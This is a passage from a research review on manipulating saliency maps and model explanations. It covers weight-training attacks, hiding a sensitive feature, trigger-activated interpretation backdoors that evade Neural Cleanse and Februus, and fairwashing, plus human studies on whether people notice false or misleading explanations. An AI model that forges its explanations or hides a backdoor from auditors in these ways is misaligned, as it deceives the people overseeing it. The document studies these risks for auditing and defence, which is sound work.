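For neural networks, they find the manipulated model by training. The loss has the same two parts as in the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, but the search changes the weights rather than the image:

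$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{x}\|g(x) - \tilde{g}(x)\|^2 + \gamma\sum_{x}\|h_{\tilde{g}}(x) - h^t\|^2$$

Here $g$ is the original network, $\tilde{g}$ is the manipulated one, and the sums run over the training images. The target map showed the number 42. The experiments used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and smaller networks on two greyscale datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

On test images not used in training, the maps clearly showed a 42. Their structural similarity to the target, on a scale where 1 means identical, was about 0.8. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent, and the class probabilities stayed close to the originals. A single manipulated network produced the 42 whether the map was computed with the simple gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. When Anders and colleagues removed the off-surface part of each map, the maps of the original and manipulated networks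 looked much alike, which supports their explanation.

This is tighter control than Heo and colleagues had, because the attacker chooses the whole map and the probabilities barely change. But an auditor who saw a 42 on every picture would know something was wrong. The loss allows different targets for different groups of images, so a developer could choose less conspicuous ones, but the paper includes no test of how well that works.

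### Hiding a sensitive feature

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me* (2020), tried to hide a model's use of gender, race, age or marital status. They worked with four tables of personal records, including the COMPAS data on reoffending and a set of German credit applications. Their method needs no target map. It adds a penalty for any sensitivity to the chosen feature $j$:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{i,j}}\right|$$

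The sum runs over the $n$ people in the training data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty uses only gradients, but the feature also dropped in the rankings of five other explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, which are popular for this kind of data. In the census data, for example, gradient times input ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,500 people before the manipulation and about 3 afterward. For LIME, the number fell from about 4,000 to 29.

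These models changed more than those of Anders and colleagues. Test accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, and between 7 and 19 per cent of individual predictions changed. It is therefore less clear that the explanations were false, because the models may really have come to rely less on gender.

Dimanov and colleagues argue that the manipulated models usually still used the feature. These models were more accurate than models trained with the feature held constant, and their average output could still differ between men and women. The gradient with respect to gender can nevertheless be zero for every real person because of saturation. The data contain only two values for gender, and a model's output can be flat around each value and jump in between. But LIME and SHAP measure the effect of larger changes in a feature and would normally detect such a jump, so their low scores suggest that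 the models did rely on the feature somewhat less.

The effect on fairness was unpredictable, with some models becoming less fair and others fairer by three standard measures. Dimanov and colleagues also show that even a correct low importance score doesn't prove that a model is fair. In their example, a model ignores gender but wrongly rejects the only woman in the data and judges all four men correctly.

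### Maps that mislead only on cue

If a model's saliency maps are always wrong, anyone who looks at one might notice. A backdoored model avoids this risk because its maps change only when the input contains a trigger.

Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, trained networks with one loss for ordinary images and another for images containing a trigger. Both losses reward the correct label. The first also rewards a map like the original network's, while the second rewards a map that highlights only the border. For photographs of birds, the trigger was a popular photo filter. For chest X-rays, it was a moiré pattern, the wavy lines that appear when someone photographs a screen, so a doctor could set it off by accident.

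The X-ray network kept its accuracy. Its Grad-CAM maps were still correct for 99.9 per cent of images without the pattern, but 83.7 per cent moved to the border when the pattern was present. The simple gradient was harder to control, with success rates from 43.5 to 79.1 per cent for the same aim. Fang and Choromanska set a separate threshold for each combination of network and method, so these rates are only roughly comparable. They also trained networks that fooled three explanation methods at once.

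One common check, Neural Cleanse, detected none of these backdoors. It searches for patterns that change the label, and these backdoors leave the label the same.

Fang and Choromanska also reversed the arrangement, so that the maps are false unless the image contains the trigger. They present this as a security feature, with the trigger as a key for selected users. A company under audit could give the key to its own engineers and leave the auditor with false maps.

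Noppel's dissertation includes work from 2023 with Peter and Wressnegger on a wider range of backdoors. The trigger was a white square with a black border, 4 by 4 pixels, in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image, and it made the map show a large square. A single network could also hold four triggers, which made the map show a square, a triangle, a circle or a cross. The attacker can then choose between these maps after the model is in use by adding a different mark. Adding a mark takes almost no computation, whereas Noppel estimates that altering ten images individually to fool Grad-CAM takes about 90 seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

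The trigger had some effect on the predictions. The original network was 91.9 per cent accurate. On images with the trigger, the networks that fooled Grad-CAM were about 89 per cent accurate, and those that fooled the simple gradient were between 82 and 87 per cent accurate.

Noppel and colleagues also trained networks in which a trigger changes the label but leaves the saliency map as it was. An ordinary backdoor that changes the label tends to be detectable because the map highlights the trigger. The Februus defence uses Grad-CAM to find the suspicious patch, then paints over it. This cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor attack from 100 to 6.3 per cent. When the backdoor also controlled the map, the success rate stayed above 99 per cent because the map no longer pointed to the trigger.

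### When developers train on maps for good reasons

Some developers try to improve networks by training them on their saliency maps. They might mark the object in each photograph and penalise the network when its map highlights the background. Noppel points out that this is very similar to model manipulation, since both add a loss that rewards a particular map. The network may learn to use the object, or it may learn only to produce maps that highlight it, in which case the developer has forged explanations without meaning to.

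*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) compares networks trained to tell real irises from fakes and other unusual cases, such as printouts, patterned contact lenses and diseased eyes. Some networks learned from maps of the features that people considered important, and others from a deliberately misleading map that highlights only the edges of the image. The first group was 97.2 per cent accurate and the second 97.7 per cent. High accuracy after such training is therefore not evidence that a network uses the regions highlighted in its maps.

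The misleading map marks 28 cells around the edge of a 7 by 7 grid. Piland and colleagues designed it to spread importance about as widely as in networks trained on genuine maps, so a check on how concentrated the maps are would show nothing unusual.

DiffGradCAM is a proposed remedy. Only differences between class scores affect the probabilities, so it replaces the single class score in Grad-CAM with that score minus the average of all the other class scores. On ordinary ImageNet networks, its maps are almost identical to Grad-CAM's.

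To test this, they fine-tuned four ImageNet networks on the misleading map for one pass through the training data and measured the mean squared change in the maps. They also included Grad-CAM++, an existing variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately.

| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
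| DiffGradCAM | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |

DiffGradCAM changed much less than Grad-CAM on three of the networks, but not on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Grad-CAM++ changed about as little on the same three without using differences between scores, so something other than the differences may also help.

Piland and colleagues also did not train a network to fool DiffGradCAM itself. Subtracting the other scores removes any term the developer has added equally to all of them, but not a term added to only one class, such as the $10(c - 0.5b)$ in the truck example. A developer who knew that the auditor would use DiffGradCAM could therefore train a network to fool it.

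They decided against a removal test, arguing that it measures how an explanation responds to changes in the pixels, while this attack manipulates the network's internal activity. But Heo and colleagues used one on a similarly manipulated network and found that the highlighted regions mattered less than random ones.

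## Why does a manipulated map look plausible to a human reader?

An attack on a saliency map achieves little if readers don't believe the result. Ghorbani and colleagues don't report showing the truck's altered map to anyone, so we have no direct evidence that people find the cloud convincing. But other researchers have studied how people read genuine saliency maps, and have found that several real classifiers rely on the background of a picture. This work suggests five reasons why a reader might accept the map, some supported by experiments and others only inferred.

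### A compact patch looks like an object

The truck attack raises the scores inside superpixels, so the bright area can take on the outline of the cloud. A reader can easily identify a bright cloud, but not scattered bright specks. Not every manipulated map has this advantage. Ghorbani and colleagues note that their mass-centre attack moved importance to features that people would not consider salient.

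In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) tested how people decide whether a map matches an object. They computed Grad-CAM maps for ImageNet photographs and deliberately chose imperfect ones. Some covered the object but spilled well beyond it, some lay inside the object but covered little of it, and others overlapped it only partly. Each of 90 participants judged 60 maps. For each map, participants saw the photograph with the object outlined, alongside nine versions of the map in different display settings, and picked every version they thought captured the object.

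On average, participants approved 3.6 of the nine versions when the map spilled over, but only 2.4 when it covered too little. They were also more likely to approve maps with a few concentrated bright areas, especially when the maps spilled over. An attacker may therefore not need to follow the cloud's edge exactly. A reader would probably prefer a highlight that covers the cloud and some of the surrounding sky to a small bright spot in the middle of it.

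The display also affected how many versions participants approved. A third of them saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines, and a third saw plain masks, which show everything above a threshold identically. For maps that spilled over, participants approved an average of 3.9 versions with heatmaps, 4.2 with contours and 2.6 with masks. Readers can dismiss a dim area of a heatmap as unimportant, which they can't do with a mask. The most influential heatmap setting was the score below which the colour scale stays dark. An auditee who draws the heatmap could therefore make it match an object better without changing any scores.

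Zhao and colleagues told participants which object to look for and asked only whether the map captured it, not what the classifier had relied on. The experiment therefore shows that coverage and concentration affect whether a map seems to match an object, but the claim that a good match makes people believe the map is still an inference.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that inference. The researchers showed 166 graduates in information or communication technology one of three kinds of map for the same network: the soft blobs of Grad-CAM, the cut-out segments of LIME, or the edge-like drawings of guided backpropagation. They had expected people to prefer the edge-like drawings, but found no significant differences in satisfaction, trust in the maps or trust in the classifier.

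The kind of map did affect how well people understood the classifier. When participants estimated how often it was right about a given class, the Grad-CAM group was off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 for guided backpropagation and 21 for LIME. But none of these maps looks like random specks, so we still don't know whether people trust a compact patch more than noise.

### Classifiers do take shortcuts

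Classifiers don't always use the object itself, so a reader can't dismiss the bright cloud just because it isn't part of the truck. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a competition-winning classifier that recognised boats by the water around them and trains by the rails. Photographs of trucks often include sky, so a reader can easily believe that a classifier might associate the two.

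In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier built with Fisher vectors, an older technique, and trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. It recognised horses well, but its layer-wise relevance propagation maps for some horse pictures were brightest in the lower left corner, where a line of text credited the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and the classifier had learned to use it to recognise horses.

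Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag by editing pictures. When they cut out the tag, the evidence for "horse" became much weaker. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse". For a neural network trained on the same task, the saliency map highlighted the horse and rider instead, and removing the tag made almost no difference.

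In both the horse map and the manipulated truck map, the label is correct and the bright area is somewhere other than the object. The editing that followed made the horse map a discovery. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* suggests that, in extreme cases, an explanation can reveal a classifier's misbehaviour from a single test image. Someone who has learned to read maps this way is also more easily misled by a single manipulated image.

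An experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, shows how readily people accept a shortcut as the explanation. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image.

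They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
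|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students were right to change their minds, because the classifier did use snow. Both of its mistakes also fitted the snow explanation, and 12 students had thought of snow before seeing any highlights. But no group saw a good classifier with a false map pointing at the snow, so we can't tell whether the students would have rejected one. We can only infer that people would accept a false explanation from the fact that these students accepted a true one. Experiments with deliberately false explanations can test this more directly.

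### The reader supplies the reason

A saliency map shows where the scores are high but not why. A highlighted cloud might count as evidence for "truck", count against it, or, as in the invented truck classifiers, barely affect the decision. Many readers will probably think only of the first possibility. Ghorbani and colleagues say that users often read maps causally, as if a tumour were malignant "because of" the highlighted section, though this is their observation, not a measured result.

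Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, connect this habit with the way people explain one another's behaviour. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants attributed emotions and intentions to simple animated shapes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers treat highlighted text similarly. Readers may assume that the model picked out the important words and then decided, or decided and then picked out its evidence, although the highlighting guarantees neither.

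A text classifier may not use the meaning of the words it selects, though a reader would naturally assume that it does. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this concern on classifiers in which one part selects some of the words and another part sees only those words. On news articles with four possible topics, they correctly predicted the classifiers' decisions from the positions of the selected words alone 35 to 42 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. This doesn't prove that the classifiers used the positions, but it means that readers cannot simply assume they used the meaning.

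Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, measured what readers bring to a map. They propose that people first expect a classifier to decide as they would, then compare its map with the one they would have drawn themselves. In simplified form, the reader's belief that the classifier chose class $c$ is

$$P(c \mid e, x) \;\propto\; P(c \mid x)\; \exp\!\big[-\lambda\,\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e_c)\big)\big]$$

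Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the belief before seeing the map, $e$ is the map, and $e_c$ is the map the reader would draw for class $c$. The similarity between the two maps runs from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly a mismatch counts.

For example, suppose a reader is 80 per cent sure that the classifier chose "truck" rather than "airliner", but the map highlights the sky. The map's similarity to the one the reader would draw is 0.1 for "truck" and 0.7 for "airliner". With $\lambda = 3$, the reader's confidence in "truck" falls to about 40 per cent.

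To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, of which a ResNet-50 had misclassified 59. Participants guessed which of two labels the network had chosen, one group with a saliency map and another without. Other participants marked the regions they considered important for each label. Without a map, people expected the network to be right in 73 per cent of trials, although it was right for only about a third of the photographs. The theory's predictions correlated strongly (0.86) with the answers of the people who saw maps. Part of this fit comes from people's prior beliefs, but the theory predicted their answers significantly less well when Yang and colleagues removed the comparison of maps from it.

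The maps helped people recognise the network's mistakes, raising the share of correct guesses by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong. When the network was right, the maps made people's guesses slightly worse. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people guessed better without the map.

This is good evidence that readers interpret a map through their own expectations. But the participants had to guess the label, whereas someone who looks at the truck's map already knows that the classifier predicted "trailer truck". If the map doesn't seem to fit that label, this reader can't conclude that the classifier predicted something else, so they need another explanation. A natural one is that the classifier used a shortcut, though Yang and colleagues did not test whether people infer this.

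### Nothing else looks wrong

Someone surprised by a heatmap might check the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence for signs of tampering. In the truck attack, all three look normal. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that such attacks may be especially hard to detect because the label hasn't changed.

The attacks described earlier didn't change the label and barely changed the confidence, so there is strong evidence that a reader would see nothing unusual in either. The evidence is weaker for the photograph, because the perturbation bound limits how much pixel values change and doesn't measure what people notice.

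A correct label on a normal-looking photograph can also reassure a reader more than it should. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) made imperceptible changes to ImageNet photographs to push an untrained VGG-16 network with random weights towards the right answers. Its accuracy rose from 0.1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for a trained VGG-16 on the unaltered photographs. Anyone who saw only the altered photographs and their labels would have thought the untrained network was better.

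### There is no correct map to compare it with

A reader can check a suspicious label against the photograph, but not a saliency map, because the photograph doesn't show which pixels the classifier relied on. In their paper on faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg write that researchers can't collect a set of correct explanations to use as a standard. Models with a planted flaw, such as the husky classifier, are an exception, because their makers knew in advance what the models were likely to rely on.

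The map of the original photograph would not settle the matter either, because even an untouched map can be wrong about reliance.

Without a standard, readers judge a map by whether it looks odd to them, and they can overlook a real problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues' neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. Nobody noticed this when inspecting the maps for all 20 classes by hand. The researchers discovered it only when they used software to group similar maps, and then found that changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

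If a map does look odd, the reader still has to work out why. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) repeats Gilpin and colleagues' point that an unreasonable explanation may come from a model that processes information badly or from a method that explains the model badly. Manipulation is a third possibility, and all three could produce the same heatmap. This argument is logical and doesn't depend on an experiment or on the reader's skill.

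### A sound model or a shortcut?

A saliency map can be plausible in two ways. A reader who sees the truck highlighted may conclude that the classifier works properly, while a reader who sees the cloud highlighted may conclude that it has learned a shortcut.

*Why Should I Trust You?* describes a network that labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, with an explanation that highlighted the fretboard. According to the paper, this explanation increases trust in the classifier even though the label is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable.

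| | Map highlights the truck | Map highlights the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on the truck | The reader correctly trusts it | The reader wrongly suspects a shortcut |
| Classifier relies on the cloud | The reader wrongly trusts it | The reader correctly suspects a shortcut |

The two maps in each column can look identical, so the reader can't tell from the map alone which row applies. An auditee with a flawed model has an incentive to produce the false map in the first column, a practice called fairwashing. Someone who wants to discredit a sound model would prefer the false map in the second column. That could cause harm, for instance if a developer discards a good classifier or retrains it to fix a flaw it doesn't have.

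Published definitions of plausibility differ on whether the cloud map would count. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes in its definition the expectation that the model focuses on what a person would. By that standard, only the truck map is plausible. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines plausibility as agreement with the user's understanding of how the model works. By this definition, someone who has heard about the husky classifier may find the cloud map plausible, while someone who assumes that classifiers see as people do may not.

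### Should an explanation be plausible?

Researchers disagree about whether explanations should be plausible. *Unifying VXAI* lists plausibility as a desirable property because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls it the most fundamental property of a valid explanation, necessary for every purpose. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) makes the weaker claim that an explanation is useful only if people can understand it, and also asks for high, though not necessarily perfect, faithfulness.

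Jacovi and Goldberg object that persuasion serves whoever gives the explanation rather than the person who receives it. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, they argue that users want to understand how a model reached its decision, whether or not the decision was right. If a model gives a wrong answer with a convincing justification, an innocent mistake starts to resemble a lie. They therefore regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. They would prefer an explanation to make the model's steps clear and let users decide whether those steps are reasonable.

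Judging maps by plausibility can also favour one that has nothing to do with the model. An edge detector outlines a truck in a photograph whatever the classifier does. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, warns that people can't tell such a map from a genuine explanation by looking at it, and that confirmation bias may lead them to read the edges as reasons for the label.

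Judging maps by plausibility can also penalize accurate ones. A faithful map of the horse classifier must highlight the source tag, so it would do badly on any test that rewards highlighting the horse. The pointing game, for example, measures how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on the labelled object. Wang and Wang tried it on a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, because they could see how the classifier worked directly from its weights. They changed the weights so that the top left pixel contributed the most to every class score. Accuracy stayed at 79.5 per cent, but the pointing-game score fell from 100 per cent to zero.

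Wang and Wang regard both maps as faithful and blame the test for the low result. But the change raised every class score equally, so the corner pixel did not affect which digit the classifier chose. The new map was faithful to the raw scores but misleading about the decision, so the low result was arguably justified. The horse classifier is a better example for their argument because the tag did affect the label.

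A possible compromise is to judge explanations by whether they help people do a task. Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on faithfulness describes an imaginary system that shows why this isn't enough. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflect how the model works.

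Some of this disagreement comes from treating readability and agreement with the user's expectations as one requirement. A user needs a map that is easy to read, and a designer can provide one without making it match what the user expects. Agreement with expectations is a poor test for an auditor. An auditor who used it would reject the truck's manipulated map, but would also reject the genuine horse map and accept a fairwashed map that neatly covers the truck.

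*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a different test, which researchers proposed for written explanations and which checks whether people can use an explanation to predict what the model will do. Someone who believed the cloud map would expect the classifier to do worse on the same truck under a clear sky. If the classifier still labeled it "trailer truck", the map would have misled them, even if it had seemed plausible.

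## Do people notice when an explanation is wrong or altered?

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people a prediction test of this kind, with highlights deliberately moved away from the right place. The participants looked at graphs rather than photographs, but the experiment is fairly similar to moving a saliency map from a truck to a cloud.

Each graph was a wandering line with an added peak or valley. A simulated AI assigned the graph to class A if the added feature was a peak and to class B if it was a valley. The line had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to know which one had been added. They practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. One group saw heatmaps that marked the correct stretch of the line. For the other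 three groups, the researchers moved the highlight sideways without changing how it looked.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Average share of correct predictions | People who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the last two groups learned almost nothing about the AI. For the 85 per cent group, the true effect could be anything from no drop to a drop of about 15 percentage points, so we can't conclude that small errors are harmless.

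Participants' ratings of their understanding gave little sign of the problem. In the group with correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70 per cent group, 40 per cent agreed, although hardly anyone in that group could predict the AI's answers. Participants who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better if they had correct heatmaps, but ratings were almost unrelated to performance in the other groups.

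During the practice round, people could have discovered that the highlight was misplaced by comparing it with the AI's answers. But only the group with correct heatmaps did clearly better than chance in that round. Baer and colleagues didn't ask whether the highlight seemed to be in the wrong place, so some people may have suspected it was without knowing where else to look. Even with correct heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right.

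### Explanations built to mislead

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) designed false explanations to try to make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions and asked them which facts about a defendant a model should use. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to leave out race and gender.

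The researchers then built a classifier that did the opposite. It was a readable list of if-then rules, so they could show it to one group to test whether people who knew how it worked would trust it. Three other groups saw explanations of the classifier, also written as rules. Each explanation matched the classifier's answer for at least 97 per cent of defendants. An explanation can match the classifier this closely without mentioning race because other facts about a person correlate with race.

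Forty-one students said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are very large. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

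The false explanations contained nothing suspicious for the students to notice, and the students' written reasons show that they mainly checked for race and gender. Of six other students who could ask for more explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, only one trusted the model.

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, automated the design of misleading explanations. They first collected decisions from 272 people on four tasks: estimating someone's income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, spotting biased text, and spotting toxic text. Participants saw an AI's recommendation and a score for how much each feature or word had contributed to it. They then trained a small neural network to predict how people would respond, and it was right 65 to 79 per cent of the time, depending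 on the task.

They then searched for scores that would push people towards a chosen decision. The search started from random numbers and did not use the AI model. The scores only had to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation, so the explanations were essentially invented.

Li and Yin manipulated explanations to make people's decisions unfair, for instance by pushing them to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In the main test, 310 people saw manipulated explanations and 603 saw genuine ones from LIME or SHAP, all with the same AI recommendations. On the income and reoffending tasks, manipulation significantly widened the gap between groups in false positives, such as wrongly predicting that someone would reoffend. On the biased-text task, it widened the gap in false negatives. The evidence for toxic text was weaker.

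People rated the manipulated explanations about as highly as the genuine ones for transparency, usefulness and several other qualities. The researchers inferred from these ratings that people generally don't detect anything abnormal, but the exit survey asked for opinions of the explanations, not whether anyone had tampered with them. When the researchers used the same technique to help people, decisions became more accurate on three of the four tasks. The ratings again hardly differed, so they gave little indication of whether an explanation was helping or harming people.

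An explanation can also mislead without containing anything false. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to choose a route on a map that showed the travel times. An AI agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and they chose again. One agent gave a long, truthful and useless lecture on topics such as traffic signals and topography. Another compared its route only with slower ones. These two agents changed people's minds more than 43 per cent of the time, although people could check the travel times on the map. An agent that gave a bad recommendation without an explicit explanation changed people's minds only 10.7 per cent of the time. But this agent also listed the routes by speed, so the missing explanation may not account for the whole difference.

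### Wrong predictions with a map attached

In the truck attack, the label is right but the map is misleading. Several experiments have tested the opposite case, in which the prediction is wrong and the explanation may help people notice the error.

In *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020), Schneider, Meske and Vlachos used film reviews that a neural network had classified as positive or negative, with Grad-CAM highlighting the important words. They recruited 200 people online and removed 60 who had rushed or given the same answer every time. The remaining 140 each judged 25 reviews, rating from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the classification was correct.

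Some reviews had the network's own label, and others had the reverse label, with highlights on the words that best supported it. The average rating was 3.74 for the network's own labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and people leaned towards agreeing in both cases, even though they could read the review. Schneider and colleagues at one point define the reversed condition as a true label with a false explanation, but their printed example has a reversed label. No group saw reversed labels without highlights, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the highlights and how much from careless reading.

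In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each, including several on Grad-CAM maps of photographs. They hid the names of the predicted classes so that people had to judge from the maps. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its map and said whether they believed the prediction. In another, they saw maps for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct.

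| Task | Photographs | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Believed the prediction | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class out of four | Birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Picked the correct class out of four | ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |

People believed two thirds of the wrong predictions about birds, almost as many as the right ones. When the model was wrong, they picked the correct class only slightly more often than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues attribute the high level of belief to confirmation bias. They may be right, but some of the effect could be a habit of saying yes. The study had no comparison group without maps to test this, because people without maps would have had nothing to judge.

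They also found almost no correlation between how well a map was centred on the object and how confident people were in the prediction. This counts against the idea that a map convinces people because it covers the object neatly. But the class names were hidden, so participants may not have known which object the map was supposed to cover.

### Clinicians and heatmaps

Doctors know which parts of an X-ray should matter, so they might be quicker to notice a strange heatmap. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of them saw heatmaps with the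 AI's predictions.

Some of the models were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps accurately showed this flaw by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the figures with AI:

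| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding heatmaps raised it by only about two points, which could easily be due to chance. Many participants may not have known what to look for, because two thirds were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

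These clinicians saw evidence of a real shortcut and, on average, hardly acted on it. Many people might likewise see the cloud highlighted in the truck's manipulated map and go on trusting the classifier, though others might wrongly suspect a shortcut.

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

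In one of the harmful cases, ten clinicians followed the AI 86 per cent of the time in a test that deliberately included wrong predictions. In the other, with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate. One of the two helpful cases presented the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases, so neither used an ordinary heatmap.

The review also describes two studies that it left out of its main analysis. In the first, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heatmaps that the researchers had drawn by hand didn't reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions. In the second, which tracked eye movements, physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. Eye tracking gives more direct evidence than the ratings in other studies, because people can't notice that a map is odd if they don't look at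 it.

Much of this literature is weak. About two thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of them as having a high risk of bias. But one of the stronger studies, with 35 neurosurgeons, also found little benefit. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and only to 88.5 per cent when saliency maps were added. Of the changes that the maps prompted, 31 per cent were mistakes.

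### When poor explanations lower trust

People sometimes react against a bad explanation. The review by Ud Din and colleagues includes a study in which ten radiologists looked at saliency maps for prostate scans. They found the maps hard to interpret and trusted the AI less, mainly because the highlights were badly placed. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Nourani and colleagues in which poor explanations made people think a model was less accurate, whatever its real accuracy. Also in 2019, Papenmeier and colleagues found that a model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations both affected trust, but accuracy mattered more.

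Baer and colleagues report mixed findings on trust. Some studies found that even incorrect explanations increased trust, while others found that nonsensical ones reduced it. They also summarise an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, less accurate at identifying birds. This suggests that the non-experts were less able to reject a bad explanation.

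A plausible reading is that people notice when an explanation conflicts with what they already know about the task. The radiologists knew where a lesion should be, and the law students knew that race shouldn't count. Neither group could see whether the explanation matched the model. If this is right, trust will fall when a map looks wrong, even if it is faithful, and people will miss a false map that looks right. The clinicians in the *JAMA* study don't fit this reading well, because they had the relevant knowledge and it hardly helped them.

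### Would people notice the cloud?

No participant in these experiments saw a region-targeted map. Li and Yin say that their findings still need testing on images, so any conclusion about the truck and the cloud has to rest on experiments with other kinds of explanation.

The result of the bail experiment probably applies best to a fairwashed map, where the classifier relies on the cloud but the map highlights the truck. As with the bail explanations, readers see what they hoped to see and have no reason to look further. I expect most people would accept such a map, whether the classifier's input is a table, a text or a photograph.

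People's reaction to the cloud map is harder to predict. Readers of tables or graphs may not know which feature should matter, but anyone can see that a cloud isn't part of a truck. The attack can also move the highlight entirely off the object, whereas even the worst heatmaps in the graph experiment covered more than half of the correct stretch. People might therefore notice something odd more often than the participants in that experiment did, but they may not realise that the map is false.

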